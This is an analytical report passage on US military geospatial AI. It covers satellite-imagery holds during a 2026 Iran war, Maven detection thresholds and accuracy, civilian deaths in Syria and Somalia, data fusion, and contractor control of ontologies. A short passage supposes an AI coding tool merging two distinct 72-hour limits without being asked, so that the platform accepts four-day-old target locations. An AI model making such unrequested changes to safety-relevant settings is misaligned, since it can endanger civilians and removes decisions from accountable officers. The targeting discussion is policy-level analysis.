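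He said that a model used for targeting, warning or safe navigation might need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check", so he was not proposing to remove people everywhere. Automation, more than private supply, removes the analyst here.

Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, has continued in the same direction. According to Breaking Defense (2026), she said in May 2026 that NGA was completing an AI framework, which she called a "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization", and had opened an office to bring in commercial technology faster.

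### Who can turn off the pictures

As part of its March 2025 pause in intelligence and aid to Ukraine, the Trump administration temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified satellite images that the US government had bought. CJR's reporting leaves little doubt that the government, not the imaging firms, made this decision. Private companies had taken the images, but Ukraine received them through a US government account that the government could close.

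Planet first restricted images of the Middle East in 2026 by its own decision, and later did so at the US government's request. On 6 March, a week into the war with Iran, it imposed a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. The delay did not cover Iran, and Planet did not say whether US officials had asked for it, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Within days Planet extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran and nearby allied bases, after what it described as discussions with experts inside and outside government. On 4 April it told customers that the US government had asked all imagery providers to withhold images of the region indefinitely, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Planet complied, backdated the hold to 8 March and released images only case by case.

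Vantor can also limit who orders new images or buys old ones. A spokesman said in The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* that the company "independently determines" these limits and that no government requires them. He also told CJR that Vantor had received no explicit request from Washington. This is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that the government had asked every provider. One possible explanation is that Vantor's existing rules already did most of what officials wanted.

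The US government did not use "shutter control", its stronger power to order companies to withhold images for national security. This power comes from the federal licence that every US operator needs. No administration has ever formally invoked it, according to CJR. Since 2020, the rules have required any such restriction to cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary. An indefinite hold across much of the Middle East would have been difficult to defend under that standard, but the standard doesn't apply when a company agrees to a request.

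Refusing a request may be legally easy for a firm but commercially harder. Some US satellite operators get as much as 59% of their revenue from the country's defence and intelligence agencies, according to *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026), a Russian-language account of a New York Times investigation. Whether Planet's April decision was voluntary therefore depends partly on its ties to its largest customers. No firm in these cases cut off the US military. The government restricted what an ally and the public could see, and in 2026 it relied on private companies to do so.

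Planet's satellites kept working throughout. In early July the company reopened access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026). By October the zones in which firms would not deliver sharp images had shrunk significantly, the imagery reseller Apollo Mapping told its customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*. But in late November Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) described access to Planet's images as only partly restored. It also reported that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite firms that work with the government.

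The case for some delay is strong, because a fresh picture of a parked aircraft could help Iran hit it. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that two weeks would solve that problem and that he doubted the need for an indefinite hold. His argument works well for ships and aircraft, which move, but less well for a damaged radar station, where even an old picture could show Iran whether to strike again. But Abdel-Ghani (2026) points out in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that the restrictions also covered places with no official US military presence. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from US companies, and Iran had satellite pictures of its own. Some critics suspect that officials wanted to avoid embarrassment. The effects of the hold are consistent with that, though nobody has shown that it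 was the motive.

### What outsiders can check

Images from spy satellites are usually secret, and a government that releases one may reveal how good its cameras are. Commercial images can go to allies, reporters and courts without that risk. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi of destroying shrines in Timbuktu. Prosecutors had used satellite pictures taken before and after the attacks. In the first days of the Iran war, an Iranian drone killed six Americans at an operations centre in Kuwait, and CNN published an image of the smoking centre before the Pentagon had given details of the strike. News organisations also used commercial pictures to investigate the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

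Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, because the competing accounts have not yet settled. Even Planet's original four-day delay was longer than that.

During the longer hold, investigators turned to other suppliers. Some bought pictures from the European company Airbus, and Bellingcat, an investigative group, mapped damage with free radar data from a European satellite. The Washington Post used images released by Iran, which had reason to exaggerate its success. Its reporters compared them with older Planet pictures and lower-resolution European ones, and concluded that the Iranian images appeared genuine. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Ten of the damaged structures did not appear in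 Iran's images, and the reporters found them in Planet's archive.

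## How software detects objects in images

The Washington Post's reporters found damaged buildings by comparing pictures themselves. NGA has so many images that it needs a computer-vision model to search them first. People at several companies and agencies have already made choices that affect whether a yellow box appears around a launcher in the image an officer sees.

### From a label to a yellow box

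To train software to detect a launcher, people first label images by drawing a box around each object of interest and naming it. The images must also include things that resemble a launcher, such as fuel tankers, because a model trained only on launchers may treat every long vehicle as one. These negative examples often matter as much as the positive ones, according to NGA's former director for analysis, Shelby Pierson, in *Sensing the Threat* (2026). Training a single algorithm can take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven.

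Engineers then use the labelled images to train a model, usually a neural network, which contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The model predicts where the objects in an image are and what they are. Training software measures how far the predictions are from the labels and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this many thousands of times. The model learns whatever patterns of pixels tend to accompany a label, instead of following written rules such as "launchers have four axles". Those patterns may include parts of the background, such as the colour of the sand. Engineers test the trained model on labelled images that they kept out of training.

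A typical system cuts each new satellite image into tiles and runs the model on each tile. The model produces many candidate boxes, each with a class and a score between 0 and 1. Several boxes often cover the same truck, so the software keeps the one with the highest score and discards the others. The remaining boxes that score above a set threshold become detections. If the threshold is 0.6, the analyst never sees a box that scores 0.59. The system also has to convert each detection's position in the image into ground coordinates. Whitworth warned in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that detections without an accurate location are a problem.

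A confidence score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if about 80% of the detections with that score turn out to be correct. Engineers can check this only for the places in their test images. Pierson writes that US intelligence has little doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty.

### Who makes the choices in Maven

NGA was responsible for the whole development pipeline for Maven's models, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). It is unclear how much of that work moved under Feinberg's memo.

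In September 2025 NGA awarded a labelling contract called Sequoia to Enabled Intelligence, a company then five years old, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). The contract is worth up to $708 million over seven years. NGA (2024) gave Maven as an example of a programme that the labels would support. Enabled Intelligence's partners include Vantor, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*, so a firm that sells images to the government may also help decide what the government's models are trained to detect in them.

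Other companies have built the models. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how this worked in the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors. A defence contractor, ECS Federal, brought companies into the project and dropped them as needs changed. These companies included Microsoft, IBM and smaller AI firms such as Clarifai and CrowdAI. The programme sometimes gave several vendors the same task to see whose approach worked best, and MORSE Corporation ran continuous tests. A yellow box on Palantir's screen could therefore come from another firm's model, trained on labels made by someone else.

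Before any soldier looks at the image, someone has chosen the object classes, training pictures, labelling instructions and model. If nobody has created a class for a new kind of launcher, for example, the model may classify it as a truck or miss it. *Point, click, destroy* reports that in 2021 and 2022 the Maven team reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Soldiers keep some control because MSS lets them select algorithms. Probasco found that operators had switched some off when they noticed accuracy falling. But it is unclear from public information who sets the thresholds or whether an officer can change them.

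### Choosing a threshold

Three measures describe how well a detector works at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of real launchers that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are launchers, and it is the measure an officer looking at a yellow box most needs to know.

Suppose a region contains 100,000 objects, of which 200 are missile launchers. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate sounds excellent. It flags 180 launchers, but 1% of the other 99,800 objects is 998, so only 180 of its 1,178 flags are right. Its precision is about 15%. Raising the threshold might reduce sensitivity to 70% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%, with these results:

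| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Other objects flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (90% sensitivity, 1% false-positive rate) | 180 | 20 | 998 | 15% |
| Higher (70% sensitivity, 0.1% false-positive rate) | 140 | 60 | 100 | 58% |

Precision is low in the first case because launchers are rare. If b is the share of objects that are launchers, s is sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate, then:

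precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

If 2,000 of the same 100,000 objects were launchers, the lower threshold would give a precision of about 65%, with no change to the model. A vendor therefore cannot promise a precision without knowing how common the target is where the customer will search. An overall "accuracy" figure can be even less helpful, since a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.8% of the objects in the original example correctly.

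The lower threshold finds 40 more launchers but adds 898 false flags, or about 22 for each extra launcher. At 30 seconds a flag, one analyst would need almost ten hours to check its 1,178 flags, compared with two hours for the higher threshold's 240. The better choice depends on how many false flags an officer would accept to find one more launcher. An officer trying to protect a city from missiles might accept 50 and should then choose the lower threshold, while an officer who would accept only ten should choose the higher one. In general, if an officer would accept k false flags to find one more launcher, a candidate is worth flagging when the chance that it is real exceeds 1/(1 + k). That is about 2% for the first officer and 9% for the second.

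Engineers can measure how many launchers each threshold would miss, but they have no technical way to choose k. That choice depends on the danger from a missed launcher, the time available for checking, and the harm that would follow if nobody caught a mistake. If staff are too rushed to check properly, a false flag could lead to a tanker driver's death instead of taking up 30 seconds of an analyst's time. Setting the threshold is therefore a military judgement, even when it is a default in a company's software. The threshold should also differ between uses, because one that suits a search for possible launchers, where an analyst reviews every flag, could be dangerous for a list of targets.

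### Maven's accuracy in the field

Few figures for Maven's accuracy are public, and most come from journalists, who do not always explain what the percentages measure. In December 2017, a week after combat trials began in the Middle East, the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Manson reports that the first generation of models was much less accurate in unfamiliar terrain, below 30% and at times below 10%. *Point, click, destroy* reports that early models in Somalia labelled clouds as flying school buses, and that in Afghanistan the next year they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

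The best-known comparison of Maven with people is more than two years old. Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time. Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow. These figures don't include a false-positive rate, so readers can't calculate what share of Maven's detections were correct.

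*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still making ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine. In a square ten kilometres on each side, that would come to about 1,000, close to the number in the invented example. Without the rate of correct detections, precision remains unknown.

NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* has since made a much stronger claim, that Maven has improved its models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". This may well be true for many objects. Computer vision has improved, and Pierson notes that newer models, trained on broad collections of data, can work across different sensors and environments with fewer hand-made labels. But NGA gives no percentages and does not say which objects, terrain or human analysts it used for the comparison. The 2024 figures are therefore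 a poor guide to how Maven performs now, and no published measurement can replace them.

A detector can also be useful without matching a person's accuracy. Suppose the 2024 figures were sensitivities and soldiers had time to look at only half the images. They would find 84% of the tanks in that half, or 42% of all the tanks, while Maven would find 60% by processing all the images. Soldiers would have to examine more than 71% of the images to find more tanks than Maven. Maven can also be much faster. Just before one planned drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second.

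Pierson argues from similar reasoning that software should always scan images first, and that analysts should have to justify scanning them by hand. The argument is persuasive when nobody would otherwise look at the images. But to catch objects the model misses, analysts would also need to search a random sample of the unflagged images, and keep doing so as conditions changed.

### Snow, jungle and camouflage

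A model is most reliable on images like those it trained on. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines. People in the Afghan images stood out against dusty yellow ground, while those in the Philippines walked in front of thick green jungle. A human analyst who moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines would still recognize people, but the models had partly learned the contrast between a figure and its background.

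Weather can cause similar trouble. Snow covers a vehicle's edges and changes how much it stands out, and low winter sun lengthens its shadow. Battle damage also changes the objects themselves, and Maven's algorithms had difficulty with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. A commander can easily overlook the resulting loss of accuracy, because a model that recognises fewer launchers may put fewer flags on the screen. If sensitivity at the higher threshold fell from 70% to 30% and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the number of flags would drop from 240 to about 160. An officer could conclude that the enemy had moved launchers away, when the detector was missing 140 of the 200.

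Disguise is a harder problem than weather because an enemy can adapt to the detector. A crew can throw a net over its launcher to make the model more likely to miss it, or put out dummy launchers that the model is likely to mistake for real ones. Other crews can copy whatever works. Armies also modify their equipment, so a model trained on a fixed set of pictures goes out of date. Pierson points out that targeting can require finer distinctions than general intelligence work, such as telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, and that good labels for these are hard to get and keep current.

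When conditions change and a model becomes less accurate, developers usually collect new images, label them and retrain it. Probasco found that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps worked with developers to improve an algorithm after noticing that changing weather had made it less accurate. The programme ran on a 90-day cycle of development and testing tied to military exercises. That is quick for military procurement, but an enemy can change its camouflage within hours.

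Government rules can slow the work further. Developers often lack permission to see the classified images they need, and some approval processes freeze a model at the version that officials tested, according to Pierson. When the Maven team tried to build a submarine detector, it discovered that the Navy erased the hard drives on its submarine-hunting aircraft after every mission, which destroyed useful data. Government engineers would have the same problems with snow and jungle, and would need the same data. With a private supplier, however, the firm that has to fix the model may not be able to see the images on which it failed.

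### The Barisha strike

Better detection can help prevent civilian deaths, as the video of the shepherd suggests, but it can also endanger more people. One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the US surveillance was directed at the compound. About 300 metres away, a labourer named Barakat was travelling home from an olive press with two friends. According to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

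The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He told the US broadcaster NPR that the men had bought coffee and pumpkin seeds on the way and that he had not known what was happening. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

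On this account the detector correctly found a vehicle on the road, which any test of sensitivity would count as a success. But detecting a vehicle does not establish who is inside it. If the software had missed the vehicle, as the human observers did, the commander might never have considered an attack. More sensitive software gives commanders more objects to judge, often in a hurry, and its test scores do not measure how well they judge them. Shabibi doesn't establish what else the commander knew, so the case cannot show how heavily the decision relied on Maven.

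### Civilian deaths in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm from military action, and the US news site The Intercept published an analysis that tried to look beyond single cases. According to the Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Pentagon began using Maven's models in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase that housed US special forces. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

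Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises an analysis of Airwars data comparing the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it. Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes in the earlier period and 153 in the later one. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. About one in seven strikes reportedly killed or injured civilians before Maven, and more than one in five did afterwards.

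Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, which rose 2.4-fold, while minimum deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. Multiplied together, these increases account for the threefold rise in deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to at least 31 of 153, but with numbers this small, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

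The counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* reports that US forces had confirmed only 5 civilian deaths in the country since 2007, while Airwars estimated 91 to 167 from local reports. The new analysis has a higher minimum, 104 deaths, for just four of those years, so it may include a wider set of incidents or later evidence. The Intercept (2020) reported that looser targeting standards can lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants, which would lower the official figure.

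Other things changed in 2017 besides Maven. In March, President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2019). Before then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened these rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths without AI. Their effects are even harder to separate from Maven's because the looser rules were already in force for about nine of the 24 months that the analysis counts as "before".

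The analysis therefore cannot show that AI caused the rise in deaths, and Shabibi does not claim that it did. He says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. These figures contain no such evidence, but they don't rule out either benefit, since deaths might have risen even more without Maven. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology "critical" to protecting civilians but gave no figures for Somalia. Even if the detector were more accurate than a tired analyst, it could still contribute to more deaths by helping commanders find and attack more targets. That possibility fits both the rise in strikes and Maven's purpose of speeding up targeting.

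A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes made without it under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not have the records. In March 2026 a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had relied on AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If so, the military could not make this comparison for those strikes either.

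## How separate data are fused into one picture

A detection records that a model found something that looks like a launcher in a single image taken at a particular time. An officer wants to know where the launcher is now and whether the vehicle in this morning's satellite image is the one a drone filmed yesterday. To answer these questions, the platform has to join records that different sensors, agencies and companies made for different purposes.

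### From many feeds to one record

Fusion starts with bringing the feeds into one system. Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that MSS began as a tool for linking intelligence and operations, and that the Pentagon was working to add data on supplies, budgets and force readiness, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

Each feed has its own format. One may give positions as latitude and longitude, another as military grid references. Some use local time and others Greenwich time. Engineers write rules that convert everything to a common form. A conversion error can be large and hard to notice. If a feed's times are three hours out, the map could show a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour up to 120 kilometres from its true position.

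The hardest step is deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher at 09:00, and at 09:30 radio satellites locate a transmitter about six kilometres away. At 30 kilometres an hour the launcher could have covered 15 kilometres, so the distance doesn't rule out a match. The software or an analyst then has to judge whether the records show one vehicle that moved or two vehicles. One vehicle is the better guess in empty desert, but the match is weak near a depot with 40 military trucks, because any of them could have made the transmission.

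If reports of two launchers are wrongly matched, the picture shows only one, and staff may stop looking for the other. If two reports of the same launcher are not matched, it appears twice, which makes the enemy look stronger and could send a crew to attack a site that the launcher left half an hour ago. A stricter matching rule produces more duplicates and a looser one produces more false matches, so someone has to decide which error to risk more often, much as with a detection threshold.

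Once the platform has matched the records, it combines their contents into a single entry with properties such as type, position and unit. Sources often disagree. A rule that keeps the newest value will sometimes replace a good observation with a bad one, while a rule that favours the most trusted source may keep an old position after a launcher has moved. If the platform stores the source and date of every value, staff can find a bad match later and undo it.

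A draft for ontology engineers, marked unofficial and bearing the name of the USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team (2026) at the US Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa, sets rules for combining data from separate systems. Only one system may issue identifying numbers for each type of object, and every other system must refer to those numbers. Engineers must also keep an audit record of every merge, split and manual override. The draft is weak evidence of what any command does in practice, but its rules are sensible. Without them, two systems could give the same launcher different numbers, and nobody would know which entry to correct.

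Headquarters also keep copies of the picture in different places, and in a war they may lose contact with each other. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Ryan McLean, an Air Force Reserve major who led the MSS programme as it spread to the combatant commands, describes software built on conflict-free replicated data types, which lets people edit separate copies while the network is down and combines the edits when it returns. If one headquarters has marked a launcher as destroyed and another as moved, the software applies the same rule to both copies, perhaps keeping the later entry. Both headquarters then see the same entry, although it may be wrong.

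### Objects, properties and links

To attach a radar track, a satellite image and a signals report to one ship, the software needs a category for ships and rules about what a ship can have and do. The platform's ontology supplies both. Palantir has published a description of its Defense Ontology, which it offers to other companies as a base for military applications. One example concerns equipment, which the ontology calls "materiel":

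| Part of the ontology | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | A night-vision goggle |
| Properties | Its name, an identifying number and the kind of number, such as a National Stock Number |
| Link to a classification | Optical equipment, which belongs to electronics |
| Link to a requirement | A particular unit needs 20 of them |
| Link to an event | The unit received, issued or serviced some |
| Link to a status | How many the unit has now, and in what condition |

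An application can follow the links to find which units need goggles and how many they have. The ontology also groups types of object that share properties. Tanks, Humvees and aircraft can all count as a "Major End Item", for example, so a developer can put them all on a map with the same code. However, a new type of vehicle will be missing from the map until someone adds it to the group.

Whether the unit counts as ready to fight depends on the definition of "ready" as well as the data in the table. Suppose the unit needs 20 goggles and has 19, three of which are under repair. If "ready" means having at least 90% of the required equipment, the unit passes with 95%. If the equipment also has to work, the unit has 80% and fails. Both answers come from the same accurate data, so the person who wrote the definition has already determined which one an officer will get.

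### Counting one source twice

Fusion can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose staff wonder whether a farm building is an enemy command post, and past searches suggest that one such building in ten is. An agency then reports unusual radio traffic there. If such reports appear at 60% of real command posts and 10% of other buildings, the report is six times as likely when the building is a command post. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, multiplies the odds by that ratio:

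new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if it is a command post / chance of the report if it is not)

A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. One report multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 9, which is a 40% chance. If another agency sends a report of the same strength, the odds rise sixfold again to 36 to 9, or 80%.

Multiplying the odds again is correct only if the reports are independent, meaning that, for a given kind of building, one report doesn't make the other more likely. If the other agency just rewrote the original report, its version would appear whenever the original did, whether the building was a command post or an ordinary farm. It would multiply the odds by one and leave the chance at 40%. In many real cases the reports are partly independent, as when two agencies separately analyse the same intercepted call.

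| Relation between the reports | Factor from the later report | Final odds | Chance of a command post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6 | 36 to 9 | 80% |
| Partly overlapping | 2 | 12 to 9 | 57% |
| One repeats the other | 1 | 6 to 9 | 40% |

A commander who attacked ten such buildings, believing each had an 80% chance of being a command post, would expect to be wrong about two. If each pair of reports actually came from one source, he would be wrong about six on average. Staff can also make the opposite mistake. If they dismiss an independent report as a copy, they will put the chance at 40% when it is really 80%, and may leave a real command post alone.

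The error matters even if the platform doesn't do this arithmetic. An officer who sees entries from two agencies beside the same building will probably feel more confident, and only a record of origin can show whether that confidence is justified. The record has to go back to the original observation, because "Agency A" and "Agency B" look like different sources even when both relied on the same call.

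Several parties control that record. The agency that collected the information decides how much to reveal about its source, and may hide details to protect an informant or a method of interception. Engineers decide whether the remaining details are kept when the data are converted to the common format. Screen designers decide whether an officer can see those details without opening several menus. A private supplier may do both the engineering and the design, but government secrecy alone can make one source look like two.

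Large language models could add another copy. Suppose a model summarises both reports on the farm building and a user saves the summary to the platform as a new report. If the summary has no link to the original call, the next reader may count three independent sources, which would raise the chance to 96%, when all three come from the same call and the chance is still 40%. Engineers could prevent this by making the platform attach the original sources to every generated summary and never count the summary as separate evidence.

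### Kamien's argument about definitions

Kamien (2026) argues in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield* that the US government has lost control of what words such as "threat", "readiness" and "escalation" mean in its command software. He says it gave up that control through a series of contracts and licences that each looked harmless. Kamien founded and runs Mind-Alliance Systems, which sells intelligence and wargaming services to national security clients, and he discloses an interest in the outcome of defence contracts. A firm like his could gain if the Pentagon bought its definitions separately from its platforms.

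In this argument, a company's engineers, who may know little about the region or military doctrine, choose the conditions under which the platform labels a movement of forces a threat. The label then appears on the map and in briefings, and staff plan around it. In Kamien's experience, most senior leaders assume that the platform's categories match published doctrine, and few have ever seen the ontology. The company's choice then becomes doctrine in practice, although nobody with authority over doctrine approved it.

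Kamien imagines a platform whose warning threshold suits one adversary. When a different adversary starts moving its forces, an experienced regional analyst recognises preparations for a crisis and would set the warning at amber, but the screen shows green. Because the categories are proprietary, she can't show her commander which assumption in the software is wrong. Kamien also thinks the armed forces lose something by not writing the categories themselves, because officers understand their own concepts better when they have to argue over what counts as a warning sign.

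The usual answer to worries about proprietary software is the modular open systems approach, which US law requires for major defence acquisition programmes. It makes suppliers build systems from separable parts and publish how the parts exchange data. Kamien supports it but points out that it covers how systems connect, not what their data mean. For example, one firm's system could mark the unit with 19 goggles "ready" because it counts all 19, then send that status to another firm's system, where "ready" means that the equipment works. The message would arrive in the correct format but mislead whoever read it.

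Kamien adds that when three programmes define readiness in three ways, no single programme office is responsible for the conflicting definitions. This could also happen outside MSS. Bennet (2026), in *Anduril, Palantir Help US Army Achieve Data Baseline For NGC2 Modernization*, reports that the Army chose the defence company Anduril to lead the data baseline for its own new command system, with Palantir taking part.

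His newest concern is that an AI coding tool may rename categories or merge thresholds to make a program tidier, without accounting for the particular meaning military staff attach to them. Suppose a platform requires a "ready" unit to be able to deploy within 72 hours, and also requires staff to recheck a target's location once it is 72 hours old. A coding tool replaces both numbers with a single setting. Months later an officer relaxes the deployment standard to 96 hours, and the platform starts to accept target locations that are four days old.

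Human programmers often make the same change. It is more likely to go unnoticed when an AI tool makes it, because these tools can change far more code in a day than a reviewer can read. Ordinary software practice offers some protection, since version control records each edit and engineers can run the same tests after every update. But the tests would catch this change only if someone had written one in which the two limits differ.

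### What customers can change

The analyst with the amber warning is hypothetical, and Kamien does not describe a real case in which a supplier's category misled a commander. He bases his account of what senior leaders assume on his own experience. His claim that the definitions are proprietary and outside any institutional process is broader than some of the public evidence supports.

Palantir's published description gives its military customers a larger role. The company says it continually modifies the Defense Ontology "alongside the Services", meaning the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. "Alongside" could mean that officers approve each change or only that Palantir listens to them. Outside developers can request access to explore the ontology's structure and can build applications on it, subject to limits on which objects each application may use. But people who can read a definition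 cannot necessarily reject it.

The Pentagon has also looked beyond Palantir for some of the categories. ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Issues Inaugural Industry Challenge to Develop Data Ontology for Enterprise Workflows* describes an open call for companies to develop a global logistics ontology for MSS. The Army's unofficial draft is written for engineers who have to choose object types and decide which system has authority over each. If the draft reflects real work, at least one command was preparing its own staff to build parts of an ontology. Neither example concerns the definition of a threat, where a mistake would be most dangerous.

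Legal ownership is harder to establish, because an ontology organises the government's data but operates as part of Palantir's commercial software. Ownership depends on the licence and data-rights terms of each contract, and it could differ between a category that Palantir wrote for all its customers and one that a command added for itself. Stanley told the September conference that he would rather pay for a licence than own software, so that the supplier handles development. That makes sense for a map viewer, but the Pentagon would need separate terms for the definition of a threat.

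Kamien proposes four questions for an organisation that wants to know whether it owns its "map", by which he means the ontology and the data arranged in it. Do the categories match its shared understanding of the subject? Does the data follow them faithfully? Can staff tell in real time when events no longer fit? Can the organisation change the categories at will? He thinks a single "no" means the organisation does not own the map. That seems too strict, because the first three questions test the ontology's quality, and an ontology written entirely by the military's own officers could fail any of them. Only the fourth tests dependence on a supplier.

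Government ownership would usefully let the regional analyst inspect the threshold and ask someone to change it, but the threshold could still be wrong. The government could also have good control under a supplier's ownership if the contract let it see every definition, approve changes and keep using the definitions after changing supplier. However, the cost of changing supplier would limit how hard the Pentagon could press for such terms.

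### Definitions that the government owns

Public alternatives to a supplier's ontology have existed for years. One, the Joint Doctrine Ontology, was an attempt to turn the official US military dictionary into definitions that computers could use. Morosoff, Rudnicki and colleagues (2015), in *Joint Doctrine Ontology*, describe it as a "shadow" of the dictionary, which then contained 2,803 terms from 81 doctrinal publications. The designers planned to keep the two synchronised as doctrine changed, and to write the definitions in a formal language so that software could check them for contradictions.

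The work exposed faults in the dictionary, which defined an "operational area" as a kind of overarching term rather than a piece of territory. Its definition of a "contingency operation" included any operation that the defense secretary designates as a contingency operation. Computers have no reliable way to work out what such entries mean, though an officer usually can.

Morosoff and colleagues also found a gap in Pentagon policy, which required doctrine to cover data exchange between systems but did not require the systems to follow doctrine. They called one instruction toothless because it told military organisations to make their systems work together "to the maximum extent practicable", a standard every system already meets by definition.

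Kamien regards the project as proof that the method works, but he recognises that it revealed a difficulty in turning doctrine, which leaves room for interpretation, into the exact rules that software needs. A commander told to respond to a "serious threat" can consider the circumstances, but a platform needs a specific condition, such as a number of vehicles or a distance. Whoever writes that condition takes over part of the commander's judgement, whether it is a company or a government committee.

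Basic Formal Ontology is more general, with categories that apply to almost any subject. One category covers things that last, such as a truck, and another covers processes, such as the truck's journey. The Common Core Ontologies add intermediate categories, and specialists can build on both to describe launchers or hospitals. In February 2024 data officials from the Defense Department and the intelligence community agreed to use both as "baseline standards", according to Gambini (2024), writing for the University at Buffalo. Barry Smith, a philosopher there, leads the work on Basic Formal Ontology and also helped to design the Joint Doctrine Ontology.

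The agreement gave agencies a common starting point that no platform supplier owns. But a company could follow Basic Formal Ontology exactly and still choose its own threshold for a threat, because the standard doesn't contain one. Enforcement was also light at the start. A presentation from GSAW (2024), a workshop on satellite ground systems, describes the joint defence and intelligence working group on ontologies as making recommendations without trying to dictate compliance.

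Even where common definitions exist, engineers may not find them. McLean reports that data models and technical standards are scattered across several repositories with different classification levels and access rules, and that some are PDFs that software can't use directly. A programmer at Fort Bragg and a data officer at Indo-Pacific Command can therefore solve the same problem separately. McLean wants a single registry where any approved developer could find the authoritative version. He also notes that Palantir has competitors, including Technergetics, which has produced government-owned tools for managing ontologies.

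Kamien goes further and proposes a Joint Ontology Board of operators, intelligence officers, engineers and outside scholars. It would have the right to see suppliers' ontologies, approve definitions and thresholds, and require a reversible record of every change. It would also make each important label expire unless somebody rechecked it. If a building's "military facility" label expired, the building could not enter a strike plan until staff confirmed that the label was still correct. This rule addresses a real danger, since the error that led to the strike on the school in Minab arose from unlinked intelligence databases.

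A board that reviewed every category would be far too slow for software that changes each month. The board could reasonably leave the classification of goggles to supply staff and concentrate on the few definitions that affect warnings and targets. Delaying changes to those definitions by several weeks might do less harm than using a threshold that no officer had examined, provided commanders could make temporary changes in an emergency.

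Congress took a smaller step in section 1504 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which established a department-wide Data Ontology Governance Working Group, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The group's stated purposes are to make data work across systems, improve information sharing and support better decisions. Kamien says it will set baseline standards under the chief data officer. At the end of March 2026, about three months after the act became law, he called the arrangement "nascent" and wrote that it did not yet include the command platforms that most needed it. The group may have made progress since then. To meet his main concern, it would need the power to reject a supplier's definition on a platform that commanders already use.

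## How targets and options are ranked

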